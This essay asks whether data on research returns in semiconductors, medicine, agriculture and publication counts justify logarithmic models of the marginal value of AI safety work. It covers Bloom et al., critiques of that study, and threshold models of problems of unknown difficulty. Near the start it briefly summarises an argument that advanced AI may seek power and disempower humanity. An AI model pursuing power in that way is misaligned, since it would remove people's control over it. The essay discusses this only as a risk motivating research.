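# Do research returns data from mature fields justify logarithmic models of AI safety work?

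## Returns curves and the argument for a logarithmic one

Research has logarithmic returns when each doubling of the total effort put into a problem produces the same benefit. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 is then worth as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work. People who compare causes, mostly within effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good), have assumed logarithmic returns to estimate what one more AI safety researcher would achieve. They support the assumption with long records from semiconductors, medicine and agriculture, and with counts of scientific publications. AI safety has no such record, so the estimate depends on an inference from large, old fields to a small, young one, and that inference has several steps that can fail separately.

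AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. On loss of control, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that advanced systems will probably have long-term goals, that such goals may incline them to seek power, and that they could succeed in disempowering humanity. Technical researchers try to read the internal workings of models, test them for dangerous abilities and train them to behave as intended, while others work on policy and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. It finds that the technical side has grown about 21% a year since 2010, doubling roughly every 3.6 years. The count covers staff at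 known AI safety organisations, and an academic researcher objected in the comments that it misses many people who work on safety without using the label. The author agreed. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives a larger, less precise figure of "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI.

### Why an average will not do

Anyone deciding whether to fund or become an extra researcher wants to know the marginal value of research, which is the benefit of one more unit of effort given the effort others already put in. Dividing everything a field has achieved by the number of people who worked in it gives the average value, which is usually higher than the marginal value because people tend to pick the easy problems first. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), a researcher at Oxford, gave an example from AI safety in the talk "Prospecting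 for Gold", saying that the first book on superintelligence matters a good deal more than the 101st.

Timing also makes the average misleading. In an essay proposing a "law of logarithmic returns", Cotton-Barratt points out that the average value of research would be the right figure only if work left undone today could never be done later. Usually somebody does it later, so an extra researcher adds the difference, at each future date, between progress with them and progress without them. Calculating that difference requires a returns curve, which gives the total benefit for any total amount of effort.

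The amount of effort on the horizontal axis is the effort stock: all the research effort a problem has received up to a given date, usually counted in researcher-years. With E for the effort stock and B for the benefit, logarithmic returns mean

B = a + b · log₂ E

where b is the gain from one doubling and a is a constant. Suppose b is 10 units of benefit, whatever the units are. Moving the stock from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 gains 10 units, or 0.01 for each researcher-year added. From 2,000 to 4,000 gains another 10, now at 0.005 each, and from 4,000 to 8,000 the same again at 0.0025 each. The slope of the curve at any point is b/(E · ln 2), roughly 1.44 · b/E, so marginal value is proportional to 1 divided by the stock. An analyst who underestimates the stock by a factor of three will overestimate the value of the next researcher by the same factor, which is why it matters whether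 AI safety employs 1,100 people or several thousand.

An extra researcher-year today stays in the stock, but on a logarithmic curve its effect shrinks as the stock grows, because it becomes a smaller share of the total. If the stock grows 21% a year with or without the extra work, it will be 6.7 times larger in ten years, and the extra researcher-year's effect will be 6.7 times smaller than it was at the start. Someone who expects the decisive moment for AI safety to come in ten years should therefore divide the extra researcher-year by the stock at that time, not today's.

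Analysts can easily confuse the stock of work with the yearly flow. If the technical headcount had followed the fitted 21% curve exactly, the stock in 2025 would be a little over 3,000 researcher-years, about five times that year's 600. The choice between the two measures matters little while effort grows at a steady rate, because both double in the same time, but it matters a lot in a sudden expansion. Hiring another 600 people for one year would double the headcount but add only about a fifth to the stock.

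### The formula behind the assumption

Many people meet logarithmic returns without seeing a curve at all, through a scoring method that multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the same factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Written out, the value of one more unit of effort is the product of

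- importance: the good done per share of the problem solved;
- tractability: the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in effort;
- neglectedness: the proportional increase in effort that one more unit represents.

The last factor is just 1/E. One extra person among 100 is a 1% increase, and among 1,000 a 0.1% increase. The 80,000 Hours scoring table has this built in: a tenfold rise in staff costs a problem two points, and two points stand for a tenfold difference in effectiveness. (The table uses current staff and annual spending, so its E is the flow.)

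As it stands, the formula is an identity. The middle terms cancel, as Cotton-Barratt said in his talk when he called the factorisation "mathematically trivial", and so it holds for every returns curve there could be. Logarithmic returns come in when someone treats importance and tractability as constants, I and T. Then

dB/dE = I · T / E

and integrating both sides gives

B = I · T · ln E + constant

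which is the logarithmic curve again. Whoever scores a problem once for tractability, and keeps that score while the field grows tenfold, has adopted logarithmic returns whether or not they meant to.

Tractability need not stay constant as effort increases. The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of clearing a heap of rubbish from a backyard. Each extra hour of hauling removes about as much as the last, so the benefit is linear in effort, and tractability as the formula defines it rises in proportion to E. One commenter gave COVID vaccines as another example. At the start of the pandemic, increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have had no appreciable chance of getting a vaccine to billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. The post assumes logarithmic returns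 for most problems, with a baseline in which doubling resources once gives a 10% chance of solving the problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. The author thinks few problems that people seriously consider are that hard. This is a reasonable argument about how much problems differ in tractability, but it assumes the shape of the returns curve.

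### Two models under one name

"Each doubling solves 10% of the problem" can mean two quite different things: 10% of the original problem, or 10% of whatever remains. 80,000 Hours uses both meanings on a single page. It defines solvability as the fraction of "the remaining problem" that a doubling would solve, but its scoring table refers to the problem as defined under scale, which is the whole problem. Its announcement of the measure is inconsistent in the same way, saying that a doubling might "reduce the damage" of an easy problem by 10 to 100% and might solve "an additional 1%" of a slow one.

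The first reading is a fixed absolute gain per doubling, and it is the logarithmic curve proper. The second is a relative reduction per doubling: each doubling of the effort stock removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. People often call this logarithmic too, but it is a power law. If each doubling removes a fraction r of the remaining risk R, then after n doublings R₀ · (1 − r)ⁿ is left. The number of doublings from a starting stock E₀ is log₂(E/E₀), and substituting that for n gives

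R = R₀ · (E/E₀)^k, with k = log₂(1 − r)

For a 5% reduction per doubling, k is log₂ 0.95 (about −0.07), and for a 10% reduction it is log₂ 0.90 (about −0.15). The models below set the initial risk at 100.

| Doublings | Effort stock, as a multiple of the start | Risk left, 10 points removed per doubling | Risk left, 10% of the remainder removed | Risk left, 5% of the remainder removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
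| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| 5 | 32 | 50 | 59 | 77 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0 | 35 | 60 |
| 20 | about 1 million | impossible | 12 | 36 |

The two 10% models are practically indistinguishable over the first doubling of effort, which is presumably why they share a name. A power law with so small an exponent looks much like a logarithm over a short stretch, but the two diverge substantially further out. If each doubling cuts risk by a fixed 10 points, 32 times the effort halves the risk and about a thousand times the effort eliminates it. The curve has to stop there because risk cannot go below zero. If each doubling instead cuts the remaining risk by 10%, halving the risk takes about 96 times the effort. With a 5% cut, it takes nearly 12,000 times. Marginal value also falls a little faster under the power law, because the next researcher works on a smaller remainder. After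 five doublings, it is 1/32 of its starting level in the absolute model and about 1/54 in the 10% relative model.

The distinction matters when an analyst extends the curve across several doublings or calibrates it on data from another field, though it hardly matters to someone choosing a career this year. Some data measure absolute gains, such as years of life expectancy. Others measure relative gains, such as experience curves, in which the cost of a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cotton-Barratt connects the two with an extra assumption: if independent breakthroughs accumulate logarithmically with effort, and each multiplies the cost by some fraction, then cost follows a power law. For example, two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Data on falling chip prices can't show whether separate advances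 in AI safety would multiply the remaining risk down in the same way or each subtract a fixed amount from it.

### The inference, step by step

The main way to derive a returns curve from an old field's record is to look for linear progress over time. Cotton-Barratt points out that if resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be linear. In his example, which uses assumed figures, investment in medical research grows 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises six months a decade, so each 3% increase in resources adds 0.6 months. At that rate resources double in about 23 years, so a doubling adds around 14 months of healthy life.

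A good logarithmic fit in medicine is not enough to show that returns in AI safety are also logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt bridges the gap with a theory. Before he looked at the data, he had derived logarithmic returns from assumptions about how the costs and benefits of problems vary. He holds that with such a theory we can tell which features produce the pattern, and therefore where else to expect it. On this view, the data support the theory, and the theory justifies extending the conclusion to new fields. Others put much less weight on data. The commenter with the vaccine example called the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", a default for people who know little about how hard a problem is, to be dropped once they learn something about its structure. If that is the whole justification, records from semiconductors and agriculture add almost nothing to it. The argument that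 does rely on those records needs all of the following premises.

1. Mature research fields show logarithmic returns to their effort stock. The premise has to pick one of the two models, because a constant percentage per doubling is evidence for the power law.

2. Progress in those fields corresponds to the chance of solving AI safety problems. 80,000 Hours treats the two as exchangeable when it scores a 10% chance of solving all of a problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. But crop yields rise a little at a time, whereas a safety problem might give nothing back until someone solves it.

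3. The mechanism behind the pattern is general. It must come from something like wide variation in how hard problems are, and not from some peculiarity of chips, drugs or seeds.

4. AI safety resembles the mature fields in the ways that matter to that mechanism. Cotton-Barratt himself says that his theoretical justification breaks down at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher than logarithmic.

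5. Analysts can count the AI safety effort stock, and past work in it keeps its value. Without a count there is no E to divide by, and if old results stop being useful, the sum of all past researcher-years overstates what the field has to build on.

These imply that each doubling of the stock of AI safety effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving the problem, and that the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to that stock.

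## What the data from semiconductors, medicine, agriculture and publication counts show

The fullest records that bear on the first premise, that mature fields show logarithmic returns, come from economists who were studying something else. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the progress of several fields with the research that went into them, and Bloom and colleagues published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They wanted to test a common assumption in models of economic growth: that a fixed number of researchers can keep output growing by a fixed percentage every year. Their measure is

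research productivity = growth rate of the output ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average graduate wage, which is roughly how many people the money could hire. If research productivity were constant, as assumed, each researcher-year would add the same percentage to output, and output would grow exponentially with the effort stock. Research productivity fell in almost every case studied. That rules out the exponential curve but leaves many flatter curves, of which the logarithm is only one.

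### Chips and crops

Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Bloom and colleagues treat this as steady growth of 35% a year (a continuously compounded rate, like the others in this section). To measure research input, they added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Transistor density grew no faster at the end of this period than at the start, so research productivity fell 18-fold.

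Which research counts as work on Moore's Law is partly a judgement. Counting each firm's research only in proportion to its semiconductor patents brings the increase down to 8-fold, while under one of the broader counts it is 26-fold. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares US yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with public and private research spending on each crop from 1969 to 2009. Yields grew about 1.5% a year and roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Spending on breeding and genetic modification research grew 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. Including research on crop protection, such as pesticides, reduces the increases to 5-fold for corn, 7-fold for soybeans, 1.7-fold for cotton and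 2-fold for wheat. On this wider count, research productivity in cotton rose. Matt Clancy, in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, finds the Moore's Law pattern in corn and soybeans, but notes that research spending on cotton and wheat stayed roughly flat for long periods.

### Medicine

Pharmaceutical companies spent far more on research in 2014 than in 1970 without a matching rise in new drugs. The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) counts US Food and Drug Administration approvals of new molecular entities, which are drugs that are not variants of existing ones. The number of effective researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by graduate wages, rose 9-fold. Research productivity, measured as approvals per effective researcher, fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, leaving a 5-fold fall by 2014. Jack Scannell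 and colleagues estimated in 2012 that approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Their estimate shows a steeper decline partly because graduate wages tend to rise faster than prices, so adjusting spending for wages gives a smaller increase in research effort.

A count of approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one. It also can't show why each approval takes more work. The easy drugs may have been found first, but the appendix also cites a suggestion that companies increasingly repeat one another's failures. Cotton-Barratt, who uses drug approvals as an example of his law, concedes that running out of easy targets may not be the full explanation.

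Bloom and colleagues measured benefits to patients directly, in years of life saved. For a given disease, they multiplied the share of deaths it causes by the years of life lost per death and the percentage fall in its death rate. They lacked good figures for spending by disease, so they measured effort by counting articles in PubMed, an index of medical papers. They counted all articles on each disease and, separately, only those reporting clinical trials. For all cancers together, from 1975 to 2006, articles rose 3.5-fold and trials 14-fold, while the years of life saved per article fell by a factor of 1.2 and per trial by a factor of 4.8. The declines were larger for breast cancer and heart disease.

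They measured progress in years rather than percentages because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. In the United States it has risen by 1.8 years a decade since 1950, down from about 3.8 years a decade in the first half of the twentieth century. The highest national life expectancy for women has risen by 2.4 years a decade since 1840.

Cotton-Barratt assumes the same straight line in his medical example, where doubling resources adds about 14 months of healthy life. That gain depends heavily on how one measures effort. Cancer articles grew 4% a year and cancer trials 8.5%. At his assumed rate of six months a decade, doubling effort would therefore add about 10 months if effort is measured by articles and 5 if it is measured by trials. The rate of progress is uncertain too. US life expectancy rose more than three times as fast as he assumes, though research can't account for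 all of the rise, since incomes, diets and smoking habits also changed.

### First-rate discoveries

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns for science in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher observed that the number of first-rate discoveries rises linearly with time while resources grow exponentially, and inferred that discoveries grow with the logarithm of resources. In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher also calls this Gibbon's Law, after the historian Edward Gibbon. Rescher's explanation was that scientists run into the limits of their instruments, which Cotton-Barratt thinks would apply only in fairly restricted domains.

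The weak point is the count itself, which depends on someone deciding which discoveries are first-rate, usually by looking at what later scientists and historians singled out. If they singled out a similar number from each decade, the cumulative count will rise in a straight line whatever scientists achieved. Prizes are an extreme case, because a committee that makes one award a year produces a perfectly linear count.

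A publication count can support nearly proportional or logarithmic returns, depending on how selective it is. If every published paper counts as a discovery, output grows about as fast as effort, which is why Bloom and colleagues could use papers to measure effort. The age of the field may also matter. Roland Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors and found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones.

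### How steady the progress was

If research effort grows exponentially, a logarithmic curve predicts a constant yearly gain. Under a square-root curve, the yearly gain would grow with the square root of effort, so a 9-fold increase in researchers would triple it. Under proportional returns, the same increase would raise it 9-fold. Dividing the rise in effort by the fall in research productivity gives the change in the yearly gain, so the published figures allow a rough test. The logarithmic curve predicts a value of 1 in the last column of the table.

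| Record | Period | Yearly gain, counted in | Rise in yearly effort | Yearly gain at the end, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1971–2014 | doublings | 18-fold | 1 (assumed) |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | % growth in yield | 5- to 23-fold | 0.4 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | % growth in yield | 7- to 23-fold | 1.3 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | % growth in yield | 1.7- to 11-fold | 2.8 |
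| Wheat | 1969–2009 | % growth in yield | 2- to 6-fold | 0.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | approvals | 9-fold | 1.8 |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | years of life saved | 3.5- to 14-fold | 2.9 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | years of life saved | 6- to 16-fold | 0.7 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | years of life saved | 5- to 24-fold | 1.0 |

Leaving out transistors, for which the economists treated the growth rate as constant, the eight values range from 0.4 to 2.9, with a geometric mean of about 1.1. Given how much effort grew, the logarithm does fairly well as an average across fields, but it could be wrong by a factor of two or three for any one field. The cancer figure of 2.9 is close to what proportional returns would give if effort is measured by articles, and closer to what a square root would give if it is measured by trials. The figure would also change with different end dates, because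 the years of life saved from cancer peaked at more than 100 per 1,000 people around 1990 and fell to about 60 in the 2000s.

### The unit of output decides the shape

The table measures progress in chips by doublings and in drugs by single approvals. Different units would have given different curves from the same records.

Over t years, transistor density grows by a factor of e^(0.35t) and yearly research effort by a factor of e^(0.068t). Eliminating t gives

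density ∝ effort^(0.35/0.068) ≈ effort^5.1

so a doubling of effort went with a more than thirtyfold increase in density. Anyone who counts transistors would conclude that semiconductor research has enormous increasing returns. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

doublings of density ≈ 5.1 · log₂(effort) + constant

and now returns are logarithmic, with each doubling of effort adding about five doublings of density. The other ways of counting semiconductor research move the 5.1 to between 4.6 and 7.3. In robustness checks with different wage series, the online appendix gives 0.2 for the inverse of this exponent. For corn, the inverse is between 3.7 and 6.4, which means that a doubling of research went with only 11 to 21% more corn per acre. Counted in doublings of yield, corn research has logarithmic returns as well, on a far shallower slope.

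The most detailed published criticism of the estimates, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021), starts from this problem. By its calculations, semiconductor researchers became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014 if each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, but 64,197 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Both assumptions are compatible with exponential growth in the transistor count.

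Guzey and colleagues also object that the economists changed units between case studies, measuring progress in percentages for chips and crops but in years of life for medicine, where progress looked linear. If a unit makes past progress look steady, measured research productivity must fall by the same factor that research effort rose. They calculate that medical research productivity would have risen 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006 if the economists had assumed that each additional year of life takes more ideas than the last. They add that crop yields grew linearly in the economists' data.

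In a September 2021 reply, which Guzey and colleagues print as an appendix, Bloom and his co-authors agreed that ideas have no natural unit and said this is why they study exponential growth, which underlies rising living standards. If some outputs grow only linearly while research grows exponentially, exponential growth is even harder to achieve than they had claimed.

The reply works as a defence of their conclusion, but it doesn't help someone who wants a returns curve for deciding where to send the next researcher, because that curve's vertical axis has to measure benefit. People value years of life for their own sake, and it is reasonable to treat ten as ten times as good as one. But doublings of transistor density are a unit chosen because it makes the line straight, and nothing in the data suggests that the twentieth doubling did as much good as the first.

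Crop data make it hard to tell a fixed amount per doubling from a fixed percentage. If a yield doubles over some period, a straight line puts it at 1.5 times its starting level halfway through, and an exponential curve puts it at 1.41, a gap of about 6%. Bad weather and pests cause large one-year drops in the same series, which make so small a gap hard to detect. The two models of risk per doubling therefore both fit the agricultural record, since their predictions differ noticeably only after many doublings.

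### Yearly and cumulative effort

The economists measured effort per year, whereas the logarithmic model of AI safety work uses the total effort accumulated so far, or the effort stock. The two measures are interchangeable while yearly effort grows at a steady exponential rate g, because the stock then equals yearly effort divided by g. The stock equals about 15 years of research at the current level if effort grows by 6.8% a year, as in the semiconductor industry, and about 33 years if it grows by 3%, as in Cotton-Barratt's medical example.

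Yearly research effort and the accumulated stock of research give different predictions once the growth rate of research changes. If semiconductor firms had frozen their research at its 2014 level, a curve drawn against yearly effort would predict no further progress. But the stock would keep growing, doubling in about 15 years and again in the next 29. A curve drawn against the stock would predict five more doublings of density in the first 15 years and another five in the next 29, compared with five every ten years when research was growing.

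Economists have a model that supports using the stock. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where A is the output, I is yearly research effort and θ is a constant. The parameter β sets how quickly progress gets harder as A rises, and λ sets how much is lost when many people work at once. If λ is 1, nothing is lost, and integrating both sides gives

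A^β = β · θ · E + constant

with E the effort stock. Once the stock is large, A is proportional to E^(1/β), whether or not effort grew steadily on the way. A β of 0.2 gives the fifth power again. With λ below 1, timing matters: a thousand researchers in one year achieve less than a hundred a year for ten years. Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 1 as their baseline, but say that such losses could well appear if a field tried to double its research within a single year.

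Alston and Pardey's main objection in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (2022) is that dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers ignores how research builds a stock of knowledge, which raises productivity over many later years and also depreciates. The depreciation is not visible when growth is steady. If knowledge lost 10% of its usefulness each year, the useful stock in semiconductors would be equal to about 6 years of current research instead of 15, but it would still grow at 6.8% a year and the fitted curve would have the same shape.

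Periods of uneven growth, such as Clancy's flat stretches in cotton and wheat, are therefore the informative ones. By the wider count, research grew slowly for both crops, but yield growth nearly tripled in cotton and halved in wheat.

### Disputes over how much research there was

Guzey and colleagues also show how the 18-fold fall in semiconductor research productivity could disappear. They first remove research unrelated to semiconductors, which leaves the economists' own lower figure of 8. They then assume that half of the remaining work no longer concerned transistor density, that the average researcher had become a quarter as productive because the best engineers had moved to software, and that firms had become half as efficient as they aged. With all four adjustments, finding ideas has become twice as easy. They call the exercise hypothetical and find it implausible that the number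 of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. Bloom and his co-authors made the same point in reply, asking whether anyone believes that as many researchers of constant quality were working on Moore's Law in 1975 as in 2005.

The adjustments matter for applying the data to AI safety because some of them attribute falling productivity to causes other than ideas running out. If semiconductor research slowed because its firms grew old and bureaucratic, a young field of small organisations would not necessarily follow the same curve, and the premise that the mechanism is general would fail.

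The economists correct for talent by weighting researchers by their wages. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies much less than ability. They give the example of Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers. He earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for male graduates.

Better statistics may not settle any of this. Erdil and colleagues, who also estimate returns in software, describe the ratio of growth rates that Bloom and colleagues use as a rough estimate. They find that in many practical cases no available measure of effort significantly improves the model's fit over setting λ to zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on progress, a conclusion nobody believes. Two smooth upward trends show very little about how one depends on the other, because almost anything else that grew steadily over those decades would fit as well.

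### Fields that kept their yardstick

The case studies weren't a random sample of research. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, the economists explain that they considered many cases and kept those in which they could match an output to the research behind it. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they didn't know how to add up the relevant research. So the dataset leaves out fields in which progress came from a succession of different technologies, because nobody can say what the effort stock was in those fields.

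Guzey and colleagues similarly argue that an economist working a century or two earlier would have had to study mechanical gears, electromechanical relays or vacuum tubes, without being able to know that transistors would make them obsolete. They also quote an interview in which Bloom said that progress in individual areas obviously slows down, and that the open question is whether enough new fields appear to compensate.

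To answer that question, Bloom and colleagues looked at the whole US economy, whose growth would reflect any new fields. They measured output by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic output that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and research productivity fell 41-fold. Using company accounts, they also found that research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms they checked. Guzey and colleagues reject total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. It fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. This is a strong objection to treating the national figures as a record of discovery, so the case studies are the better evidence, although their results depend on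 which cases were selected.

In semiconductors, agriculture and medicine, people agreed for decades to measure progress by transistors per chip, bushels per acre and years of life. While they did, research grew exponentially and gains were roughly steady. Chips and crop yields improved by a similar percentage each year, and medicine added a similar amount of life. A logarithmic curve is a fair summary of this pattern, provided benefit is measured in the units that made the gains look steady.

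## From a growth rate to the chance of solving one problem

Transistor density, crop yields and life expectancy all improve gradually, but the benefit of AI safety research may not. If the task is to keep a very capable system under human control, a method that almost works, or that arrives after someone has deployed the system, may be worth little. The value of the research then depends on the probability that researchers solve the problem by some deadline, which a growth rate doesn't give.

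Getting from one to the other takes a second function. Suppose someone had a good measure of progress in AI safety, Q, and knew that each doubling of the effort stock E raised it by one step. The chance of success would be

P(solved by effort E) = G(Q(E))

where G(q) is the probability that q steps are enough. If the number of steps required is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, every doubling adds 10 percentage points. If everyone knows that the answer is eight, the first seven doublings add nothing and the eighth adds 100 points. Progress is logarithmic in both cases. The records from mature fields bear only on Q, and even there the shape of the curve depends on the unit of output. They contain nothing about G, because nobody ever named a transistor density at which the semiconductor industry would have finished.

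### A threshold of unknown size

In a 2014 essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt offered a way to model the chance of solving one problem without using Q. He assumes that each problem has a difficulty threshold, D, which is the amount of effort that solves it completely, with nothing gained before that point. He has in mind problems that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling an old conjecture about prime numbers, or writing down a concrete description of human values, which is close to some work in AI safety. In a follow-up, he contrasts the search for a malaria vaccine, which fits the model, with handing out bednets, where the cost-effectiveness is roughly known and the work only needs scaling up.

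The model is for cases in which nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. A belief that passes must spread widely on a logarithmic scale. He expects it to be smooth as well, usually with a single hump, so it can't be far from flat over a limited stretch. He therefore replaces it with a belief that is exactly flat between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. This is a log-uniform belief, which gives every doubling within the range the same probability. The chance of success by total effort z is the share of the range that z covers:

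P(D ≤ z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Differentiating gives the chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem:

dP/dz = 1 / (z · ln(y/x))

This is proportional to 1/z, so expected returns are logarithmic. The actual return is a single jump from nothing to everything, and the expected curve is smooth only because we don't know where the jump is.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that x is 1,000 researcher-years and y is 1,000,000. A factor of a thousand is almost exactly ten doublings, so each doubling is worth 10 percentage points, and the chance of success by 10,000 researcher-years is one in three. At that stock, one more researcher-year has about a 1 in 69,000 chance of making the difference. The upper limit matters less than one might fear. Raising it from a million to a billion gives about twenty doublings instead of ten and halves the value of each. (With a third of the probability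 in each tenfold range, the example narrowly fails the 30% test, but a slightly wider range would pass.)

### After years without success

These formulas describe a belief held before work begins. If researchers have already put in z units of effort without success, and would have recognised success, then D must be larger than z. Cotton-Barratt cuts off the part of the belief below z and scales up the rest, so that the chance from one more unit becomes

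1 / (z · ln(y/z))

The result no longer depends on the lower limit x. After 10,000 researcher-years without a solution, 6.6 doublings remain before the upper limit, so the next doubling has a 15% chance of solving the problem, and one more researcher-year has about a 1 in 46,000 chance.

Under this belief, each doubling that fails raises the chance that the next will succeed. That chance is 18% after 20,000 researcher-years, 30% after 100,000 and 100% after 500,000, because the belief rules out difficulties above a million. The chance per researcher-year falls at first, then rises once the stock passes a million divided by e, or about 370,000. Few people who had watched half a million researcher-years fail would be certain that the next half million would succeed, so the upper part of the range is hard to take literally. Because the chance of success changes with each failed doubling, returns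 are exactly logarithmic only for someone assessing the whole programme in advance.

A Pareto belief avoids the upper limit. After z units of failure, it sets the chance that the difficulty exceeds some larger amount z′ at

P(D > z′) = (z/z′)^α

The next unit of work then has a chance of α/z of solving the problem, and the next doubling has a chance of 1 − 2^(−α), however long the work has gone on. With an α of about 0.23, the next doubling has the same 15% chance after 10,000 researcher-years, and still has a 15% chance after 100,000. If 10,000 researcher-years have passed without a solution, this α implies a 34% chance that the problem will take more than a million, which the log-uniform belief rules out.

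These are the two models called "logarithmic". With a log-uniform belief, each doubling of the planned total lowers the chance of failure by a fixed number of percentage points. With a Pareto belief, each doubling lowers the remaining chance of failure by a fixed percentage, which is the power law with k = −α. So for a single threshold problem, choosing between the two models means deciding whether one is sure that the problem's difficulty is below some limit.

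The Pareto belief came from forecasting. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) applied it to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They were estimating when researchers would first have a clear idea of how much work remained, which would happen before the work was finished. *New Paper*, a notice of the work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports their conclusion that a Pareto belief favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed belief with the same median would.

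One of their justifications was Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt, after n failures, at 1/(n + 2). Applied repeatedly, the rule gives about a 50% chance of success by the time the number of attempts has doubled, which corresponds to an α of 1. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it starts by giving the first attempt a 50% chance. The post recommends using comparable cases or common sense to set a lower starting probability. The choice matters because, with 10,000 researcher-years already spent, an α of 1 makes the next one more than four times as valuable as an α of 0.23 does.

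### A forecaster who knows a little more

Now suppose someone does have a rough idea of the difficulty. Their best guess is 100,000 researcher-years, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. They are still quite uncertain, since this gives about a 95% chance that the difficulty lies between 10,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. The table compares this belief with the log-uniform one and with a much wider bell curve, whose standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude just satisfies Cotton-Barratt's 30% test.

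| Doubling that starts at (researcher-years) | Log-uniform, 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Bell curve, half an order of magnitude | Bell curve, 1.3 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 points | 0.6 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 23 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 23 | 9 |
| 500,000 | 10 | 6 | 7 |

With the narrower bell curve, doubling the stock from 50,000 is worth almost four times as much as doubling it from 10,000. The value of each additional researcher-year rises until the stock reaches about 27,000, then falls because the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the doubling's value. A researcher-year at 50,000 is still worth about 1.2 times as much as one at 10,000, whereas on a logarithmic curve it would be worth a fifth as much.

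The wider bell curve stays between 7 and 9 points from 10,000 to 1,000,000, so the flat approximation is reasonable for a forecaster as ignorant as Cotton-Barratt requires. He similarly says that in his own example the approximation is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. The narrower curve puts 68% of the probability in the tenfold range around its centre, so it fails his test by a wide margin and doesn't contradict his derivation. But it shows that a forecaster needs to know only a little before the derivation stops applying. At the estimated 2025 stock of a little over 3,000 researcher-years of technical AI safety work, the next doubling is worth about sixteen times as much under the log-uniform belief as under the narrower bell curve.

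### An argument from ignorance

This argument doesn't use data on chips, medicine or crops. It assumes that there is a threshold, that the forecaster doesn't know its order of magnitude, and that their belief about it is smooth. More data from mature fields would therefore give someone who rejects the argument no reason to accept it. The mature-field data and the threshold model may both lead to a logarithm, but they concern different things, so their agreement is weak corroboration at best.

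The resulting curve also describes a forecaster's beliefs rather than the field itself, so two people with different information can both reason correctly and have different returns curves for the same problem. As researchers learn what a solution would involve, their beliefs should narrow, which weakens the case for logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt recognises a version of this with fusion. Nobody thinks another $100 spent today will solve fusion today, because people can see that the solution isn't that close. He replies that decisions depend on the effect of extra work over the longer run, and that the region with no chance of success has much less influence on this longer-run effect. This is fair when the region is short, but in the narrower bell curve above, it covers all AI safety work so far and at least one more doubling.

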